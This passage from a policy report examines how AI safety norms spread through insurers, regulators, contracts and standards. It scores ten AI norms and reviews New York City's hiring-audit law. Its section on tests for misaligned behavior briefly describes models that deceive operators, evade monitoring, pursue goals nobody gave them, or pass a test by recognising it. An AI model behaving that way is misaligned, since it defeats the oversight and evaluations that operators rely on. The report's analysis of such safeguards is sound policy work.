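Developers can also keep a model out of Europe, even if they can't make a separate European version. In 2024 Meta released new image-reading Llama models in the United States but withheld them from Europe, citing unpredictable regulation there. If a European rule is expensive enough to meet, a developer may do the same, and Americans would then get a model that hadn't met the rule.

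The postponed duties would have mattered more to an American company that only uses AI. A vendor of hiring software with customers in both Chicago and Berlin might have rebuilt its testing by August 2026 and used the new process for everyone. It now has at least 16 more months, and few finished standards to follow.

### What insurers exclude and what they ask

So far, insurers have done more to limit what they cover than to tell companies how to use AI safely, even though they made multifactor login close to compulsory for many small companies.

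Verisk, a company whose standard policy forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest one removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation if they arise from generative AI. Another removes only the coverage for defamation and similar harms. For some kinds of professional and management liability, the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI.

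Suppose a restaurant's chatbot tells a customer with a nut allergy that a dish is safe, and the customer ends up in the hospital. Under an ordinary liability policy, the insurer would probably defend the restaurant and pay a valid claim. If the policy included Verisk's broadest exclusion, the insurer could refuse.

The exclusion gives the restaurant little guidance because it applies equally whether the restaurant tested its chatbot on hundreds of allergy questions or never tested it. The owner might drop the chatbot or buy separate cover, but has no insurance reason to improve it.

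Policies written specifically for AI give companies a better incentive. The insurer can test a system before setting a price, and a company whose system does badly can expect a higher price or no offer. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025. If a chatbot answers 95 percent of test questions correctly at the start and later drops to 85 percent, such a policy might pay for the resulting losses.

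The clearest link between insurance and a named standard comes from AIUC, a startup that insures AI agents and wrote its own standard for them, AIUC-1. The standard draws on NIST's AI RMF and ISO 42001 but also involves technical tests of the agent. These are repeated every quarter, which suits AI agents because they change often. Desai reports that AIUC and the American accountants' professional body now offer AIUC-1 certification together with SOC 2, a common audit of a technology company's security controls.

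The link is weaker elsewhere. A company that applies for liability or cyber insurance can expect questions about where it uses AI, whether a person reviews important decisions and what its contracts with AI vendors say. The insurer may also ask whether it follows a framework such as NIST's. There is little public evidence that answering yes lowers the premium, and the same is true of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. There is also little evidence that insurers reject companies for lacking an ISO 42001 certificate.

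One reason may be that insurers don't yet know which measures prevent losses. Claims over AI are newer and much more varied than the ransomware claims that led insurers to insist on multifactor login. A wrong answer about allergies, a biased hiring tool and an agent that deletes a customer's files have no obvious common remedy that an insurer could ask about on an application form.

The most an insurer can do to a company is refuse to cover it. That can be a serious threat to a small vendor whose customers require it to carry insurance. It has less effect on the largest developers, which can pay many claims themselves. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly couldn't get enough cover from insurers and so were considering setting aside investors' money for lawsuits, but both kept selling their models.

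## Which safety norms spread, and which do not?

Insurers could make multifactor login nearly compulsory because they could ask about it on a form and turn away companies that answered no. They could check some AI safety measures nearly as well this way, such as whether a company keeps a list of the AI systems it uses. A form would not work nearly as well for others, such as testing whether a model deceives its operators. Whether insurers can check a measure with a form is therefore a rough guide to whether it will spread as a norm, meaning a practice that companies come to expect of one another.

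### Five questions to ask of a norm

The history of cybersecurity rules and bank models suggests five questions:

- Can someone refuse business or a license to a company that ignores the norm? A fine is weaker, because a company can decide to risk it.
- Can a person who isn't a specialist check it from records? Purchasing staff can read a list or a log, but few of them can judge a hacking test.
- Does it pass to suppliers, through contract terms or a customer's questions?
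- Is one process for all customers cheaper than several? This applies Bradford's idea of non-divisibility to a single practice.
- Does the enforcing institution want the result for itself? The Pentagon is worse off if a supplier leaks a missile drawing, but a city agency loses nothing if an employer skips an audit.

A yes earns two points, "partly" earns one and a no earns none, so the maximum is ten. A score of seven or more predicts that many companies will adopt the norm voluntarily. Four to six predicts that it will be adopted mostly by companies with a legal duty or a customer that demands it. Three or less predicts patchy compliance even where a law requires the norm.

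The questions, points and scores are untested judgments made for this report, and a reasonable person could change most of the totals by a point or two.

### Seven older norms

| Norm | Can refuse business | Checkable from records | Passes to suppliers | One process is cheaper | Enforcer wants it | Score | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic product security rating (Orange Book C2) | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 7 | Its features became ordinary |
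| Bank model inventories | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 7 | Common at banks, with little evidence elsewhere |
| Defense contractors' security controls | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | 6 | Reached distant suppliers, often only on paper |
| Independent validation of bank models | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | 5 | Normal at large banks, thinner at small ones |
| Breach notices | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | 5 | Law in all 50 states |
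| Higher product security ratings (B1 and above) | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly | 4 | Stayed in special editions |
| New York City's hiring audits | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | 2 | Few employers posted one |

The two Orange Book rows make a good comparison because the same evaluators graded both kinds of product for the same government buyers. The main difference was that manufacturers could build C2's features into the version they sold to everyone.

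Inventories and validation are a similar pair, since SR 11-7, the bank regulators' 2011 letter on models, called for both. A bank can keep one list for the whole company, but validating each model takes a specialist's time. Deloitte's *EMEA Model Risk Management Survey 2025* (2025) covered 87 banks in Europe, the Middle East and South Africa. Three-quarters of them listed at least 75 percent of their models. The banks validated 39 percent of their models every year and the rest less often, which can be sensible for a minor model.

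In earlier editions of Deloitte's survey, most banks used SR 11-7's definition of a model, although the letter could bind only their American operations, if they had any. This is fairly good evidence that the definition spread beyond the operations it could bind. But Deloitte sells advice on model risk, and most respondents were describing work they ran themselves.

The table fits history better than it should because the person who scored the cases already knew how each one turned out. The New York law deserves a closer look because it is the only AI rule in the table and researchers have counted what employers did.

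### Looking for New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must get an independent bias audit every year, post a summary and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the women's *impact ratio* is 35 divided by 50, or 0.7.

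Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer could post a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, although it might face a discrimination claim under other laws.

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes how 155 student investigators searched for these audits in October and November 2023. The researchers started with employers that had hired recent Cornell University graduates, then added large internship providers and employers they already knew had posted an audit. After removing employers far from New York, they drew a random sample of 391. Each student searched an employer's website and job profiles for up to 30 minutes, as a determined applicant might. The researchers checked the students' findings, and Consumer Reports found two more audits by emailing the employers to ask what the students had missed.

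The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, or about 5 percent and 3 percent of the sample. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. The sample included employers already known to have posted an audit, which probably raised these figures.

The 95 percent of employers may not all have broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software and only one may need an audit. Each employer decides whether the law covers its use, and outsiders can't see how it decided.

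Of the 26 employers that replied to the emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but avoided them for New York jobs to comply with the law. The study uses the term *null compliance* for cases like these, where an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one.

The study has other limits. Employers that hire Cornell graduates mostly offer professional jobs, so a study of warehouses or restaurants might have found something different. The students didn't apply for any jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants. They also searched within months of the law taking effect, when some employers may still have been looking for an auditor.

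The audits that employers did post look suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for a single continuing violation, but publishing a bad ratio could help someone win a discrimination case that costs the employer much more.

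A later count, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), found more audits but no large change. It collected 44 reports covering 116 audits through early November 2024. It found audits for about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, although more than 98 percent of those companies use applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report. Much of that software may fall outside the law. Missing demographic data also weakened the results. Many tools with acceptable reported ratios could have true ratios below 0.8, depending on how applicants of unknown race or sex fared.

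One problem is that the rules leave so much to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they don't specify how auditors get access to the software, what evidence they should collect, how to interpret it, or whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. A number that looks easy to check can therefore mean different things at different employers.

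The city did little to find out. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a state audit of the law's first two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency responsible. That agency found one problem in the audits posted by 32 employers, while the state auditors found at least 17 possible problems in the same set. The agency has since agreed to most of the state auditors' recommended changes.

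### Where the five questions go wrong

The scoring's clearest error is on breach notification. A score of five predicts that the norm will stay among companies with a duty to notify, but every state eventually imposed that duty. The questions cover how a practice spreads between companies, not how easily one legislature can copy another's law or whether voters notice when their state lacks one.

The questions would also have failed to predict the spread of safety frameworks, which AI developers published before any law required them. In 2023 nobody could refuse a license to a developer that lacked a framework, and there was no enforcer to demand one. The norm would have scored about three, yet five major developers had published a framework by early 2025. A norm may not need an enforcer to spread among a small group of companies that compete for the same staff and watch each other closely.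 This fits the imitation that DiMaggio and Powell described, although some developers probably also hoped to head off stricter laws.

The score for defense contractors' security controls is about right on reach but too high on conduct. The Pentagon could refuse a contract to a company with poor security, but for years it accepted the company's own account of its security without checking. A power that officials rarely use should perhaps earn less than two points.

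New York's hiring audits show another gap in the method. In its questions, records count as helpful, but an employer has good reason to avoid creating a record that a plaintiff could use. Companies could avoid other tests that measure harm to customers for the same reason.

Scores can also change quickly. The bank regulators' April 2026 guidance is aimed mainly at large banks, so validation at a smaller bank would now score lower than the score in the table.

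### Ten AI norms

The same questions give the following scores for AI. The last column names the institution most likely to spread each norm.

| Norm | Can refuse business | Checkable from records | Passes to suppliers | One process is cheaper | Enforcer wants it | Score | Likeliest carrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access controls | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | 9 | Defense contracts and cyber insurers |
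| System inventories | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | 8 | Bank examiners |
| Incident reporting | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | 7 | New York for developers, contracts for others |
| Protection of model weights | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | 6 | Defense Department |
| Independent validation | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | 5 | Large corporate buyers |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | 5 | European code of practice |
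| Human approval of consequential actions | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | 4 | Bank examiners |
| Tests for misaligned behavior | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly | 4 | European code of practice |
| Bias testing | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | 3 | Insurance commissioners |
| Limits on use | No | No | Partly | No | No | 1 | Developers' own terms |

Access controls decide which people and AI agents can reach which data. They score highest because companies already have much of what they need to enforce them. If a company gives an AI agent its own account, the staff who manage employees' accounts can restrict what the agent opens, and a customer can ask to see a list of those restrictions. The norm loses a point because a defense contractor can confine the strictest controls to its separate defense network.

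Some evidence suggests that companies are moving this way. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a survey of business leaders, conducted with the consulting firm McKinsey, in which the share of organizations actively reducing AI cybersecurity risks rose from 53 to 61 percent in a year. Reducing cybersecurity risks covers much more than access controls, so the survey supports the prediction only loosely.

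Inventories are inexpensive and easy to request, and bank examiners need them to decide what to inspect. Complete inventories are much harder to produce. New York City relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report documented a record number of tools. The record could mean that agencies use more AI, report it better, or both. Companies will probably also struggle to compile complete inventories, so the norm may spread widely but produce incomplete lists.

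Incident reporting should spread among developers because one report can serve several states. Other companies are more likely to adopt it through a contract term, such as the General Services Administration's notice clause. The norm scores only one point for records because a customer can check the date on a report it receives but can't easily find an incident that a supplier never reported.

Protection of model weights depends on the Defense Department's unfinished security terms. If the department published strict terms and refused contracts to developers that ignored them, the score would rise to eight. Even then, the norm would directly affect only companies that hold weights worth stealing, and not, for example, a law firm that rents a chatbot.

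Independent validation gets the same score as it did for banks, but for different reasons. American bank regulators now insist on it less, while a supplier can show one ISO 42001 certificate to many customers, including Microsoft. Buyers can read a certificate more easily than a technical evaluation, so audits of a company's procedures will probably spread faster than tests of how well its AI works. Illinois's yearly audits may push the largest developers further.

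Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help with something like a cyberattack or a biological weapon. European and American officials want these tests, and a developer can test one model for all its customers. Companies don't pass the requirement on to their suppliers, but this hardly limits adoption, because a hospital has no reason to repeat a weapons test on a model it rents. The tests are likely to become nearly universal among the few developers of the most powerful models and rare elsewhere.

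The practice of reporting comparable safety results is less likely to spread. Stanford HAI looked at what seven developers reported for their leading models and found many results on shared tests of ability, such as mathematics and coding. Its table for shared safety tests was mostly empty, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of them. The developers run their own safety tests, but outsiders can't compare the scores.

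Each consequential action that a person must approve adds to a company's costs, and the company can limit approval to cases where a law or customer insists on it. Companies will probably name a human approver in their policies, reserve real review for rare, expensive decisions and have someone monitor the rest. Colorado's new law may preserve human review for some decisions about jobs, housing and loans.

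A person who watches an agent also has to be able to stop it. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) polled workers in auditing, security, privacy and related fields. Only 12 percent said their organization had a documented, regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI, and 56 percent didn't know how long it would take to halt an AI system during a security incident. ISACA, a professional association, sells training to these workers and so may benefit from reporting gaps, but "I don't know" is a fairly believable answer.

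Tests for misaligned behavior look for a model that deceives its operators, evades monitoring or pursues goals nobody gave it. The European code and the White House accord both call for such tests in some form, but there is no agreed pass mark. A good result can mean either that the model behaves well or that it recognized the test, and a purchasing manager can't tell which from a report. In the McKinsey survey, 44 percent of organizations considered autonomous or unintended AI actions a relevant risk and 29 percent were doing something about it. Most of that work is probably ordinary monitoring, since few companies could run a test for deception.

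Bias testing has lost much of its official support in Colorado and at the White House. In the same survey, the share of organizations actively working on AI fairness fell from 29 percent to 22 percent. Insurance is a partial exception, because state commissioners license insurers and can ask to see their test results. A software company that tests its product for an insurer could also give the results to its other customers.

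Limits on use come last, with one point. They earn it because developers pass usage policies on to companies that build products with their models, though developers often can't see whether anyone follows them. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Defense Department used its power to refuse business against the company, which had kept two limits on use.

### What companies say they follow

If one institution's rules had become the default, surveys ought to show it. The most useful one is the McKinsey survey in Stanford HAI's report. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) says that about 500 organizations answered between December 2025 and January 2026, through people responsible for or expert in AI governance, risk or investment. They could name several influences on their responsible-AI decisions:

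| Rule or framework | Share of organizations influenced |
|---|---|
| GDPR, the European privacy law | 60 percent |
| European AI Act | 43 percent |
| ISO 42001 | 36 percent |
| NIST's AI RMF | 33 percent |
| US presidential order on AI | 21 percent |
| OECD AI Principles | 16 percent |
| None | 12 percent |

The survey's ranking counts against the view that NIST sets the default, but the sample covers much of the world outside China, and American companies alone might rank these rules differently. The published results also don't list Pentagon clauses, bank guidance or state laws, so the survey can't show whether the institutions behind them have taken NIST's place.

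"Influenced" is also a loose term. More than a third of the organizations named ISO 42001 as an influence, but the few available estimates suggest that only a small number of companies are certified. Some organizations may follow the standard without paying for an audit, and others may have borrowed only a heading or two.

In the American Arbitration Association's survey *The AI Governance Gap*, 87 percent of organizations had formal AI principles or policies, but only 22 percent said these were effective in practice. More than half said their structures were good but their execution was inconsistent. The association provides arbitration and mediation, so it has less to gain from a bad result than a company selling audits.

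Schellman's *The State of AI Governance 2026* (2026) surveyed 525 American professionals and found that 74 percent considered their organizations ready for an AI audit. By Schellman's measure, only 27 percent were, a gap of 47 percentage points. Schellman sells ISO 42001 certification, so it would benefit if organizations decided they were unprepared. The survey is still some evidence, because it covers Americans and Schellman inspects AI programs, and the gap is in the same direction as the arbitration association's.

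### When only the paperwork spreads

Sociologists have a well-developed explanation for that gap. Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to American anti-discrimination law. The law left many details open, so people inside companies were the first to decide what compliance meant. They created policies and offices, which gradually came to define what the law meant. Edelman called this *legal endogeneity*, according to *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024).

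The same work describes how the legal scholar Ari Waldman applied the idea to privacy. Regulators without specific requirements started to accept a company's policies and review procedures as evidence of compliance. Judges at first only mentioned these structures, then treated them as relevant, and eventually could defer to them, even though a privacy policy is weak evidence of how a company handles data.

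Suppose a hospital has an AI committee that meets every three months and approves every system it reviews. A patient sues after the hospital's sepsis software misses her infection, and the hospital offers the committee's minutes as evidence. If the court accepts them as proof of reasonable care, other hospitals will have good reason to form committees and much less reason to measure how often the software misses a case, so committees may spread without making patients safer.

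*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) argues that standardized procedures can make it easier to satisfy a test without serving its purpose, because people can predict how their compliance will be judged. This is a problem for the five questions, which give a norm two points if a non-specialist can check it from records. Those are often the records that a company can most easily produce for show. A high score is therefore better evidence that a document will spread than that the conduct behind it will.

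Rules about something measurable are harder to comply with in name only. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) makes this point about watermarks, the hidden marks that identify AI-generated content. If a company promises to mark its images, anyone with a suitable detector can look for the mark. Access controls have some of this advantage because a customer can try to open a file that should be off limits, whereas outsiders have no similar way to test a promise of "appropriate human oversight".

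A good reply to Edelman's argument is that people have to write the paperwork, and those people can become a profession with its own standards. An employee hired to keep a list of AI systems learns where the risky ones are. She meets people with the same job at other companies, hears what went wrong there, and may eventually have enough standing to delay a launch.

Banking gives the reply some support. In 2000, model validation was a few pages of regulators' advice. By 2025, 65 percent of the large banks in Deloitte's survey had stand-alone model risk teams, and in 44 percent of all the banks surveyed, the head of that work reported directly to the chief risk officer. Deloitte's figures don't show how often those teams stopped a bad model, but the teams have the access that a lone compliance officer usually lacks.

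AI governance is at a much earlier stage. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) draws on a spring 2024 survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries. Of those surveyed, 77 percent said their organizations were working on AI governance, including 30 percent of those not yet using AI. About half of AI governance professionals worked in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams. The report's publishers, the privacy association IAPP and the software vendor Credo AI, serve this profession and benefit from its growth.

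The growth is also easy to overstate. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that AI-specific governance roles expanded by 17 percent in a year, but the survey behind that figure measured the share of organizations where such roles had the main responsibility for AI governance. That share rose from 14 percent to 17 percent. Information security teams had the main responsibility more often, at 21 percent of organizations.

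McKinsey found that organizations with dedicated AI governance staff, or with an internal audit or ethics team in charge, averaged 2.6 on its four-level scale of responsible-AI practice, while those with no clearly accountable team averaged 1.8. The gap is consistent with professionals changing how companies behave, but careful companies may also be more likely to hire them. The scale is based on the practices organizations report, so a high score could partly reflect good paperwork.

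Edelman's account seems closer to what most companies do with AI now, while the reply is a reasonable forecast for companies that give these employees some power. SR 11-7 likewise said that a model's critics need influence as well as competence. An AI officer who updates the inventory but can't delay a launch will probably improve little besides the inventory.

### What would show the predictions are wrong

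These predictions are useful only if something could refute them. The following observations would count against them by the end of 2028.

| Prediction | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Inventories spread beyond banks and insurers | A representative survey finds that fewer than half of midsize American companies using AI keep a current list of their systems |
| Incident reporting becomes a normal contract term | Large companies' standard AI contracts still contain no duty to report AI incidents |
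| Rules on weights change developers' whole business | The Pentagon publishes strict terms, and developers protect only a separate government model |
| Certificates spread faster than performance tests | Buyers commonly demand error rates from an outside test and ignore ISO 42001 |
| Careful human approval stays rare | Logs from several industries show that people review most high-stakes AI actions and reject a fair number |
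| Tests for misaligned behavior stay with a few developers | Ordinary corporate buyers routinely turn down models that fail one |
| Limits on use spread least | The Pentagon accepts a limit it opposed in 2026, and other suppliers adopt it |

New York City may provide an earlier test. If its agency starts checking employers seriously and many more of them post audits, the low scores for refusal and for the enforcer's interest probably explain why so few post them now. If enforcement improves and the number of posted audits barely changes, the larger problem is probably that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. A sharp rise without better enforcement would count most against the five questions, because employers have almost no reason to comply according to their scores on those questions.

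Most of these tests need better evidence than another survey of compliance staff. New York's state auditors learned more by calling a hotline and rereading 32 audits than they could have by asking the city whether its enforcement worked.
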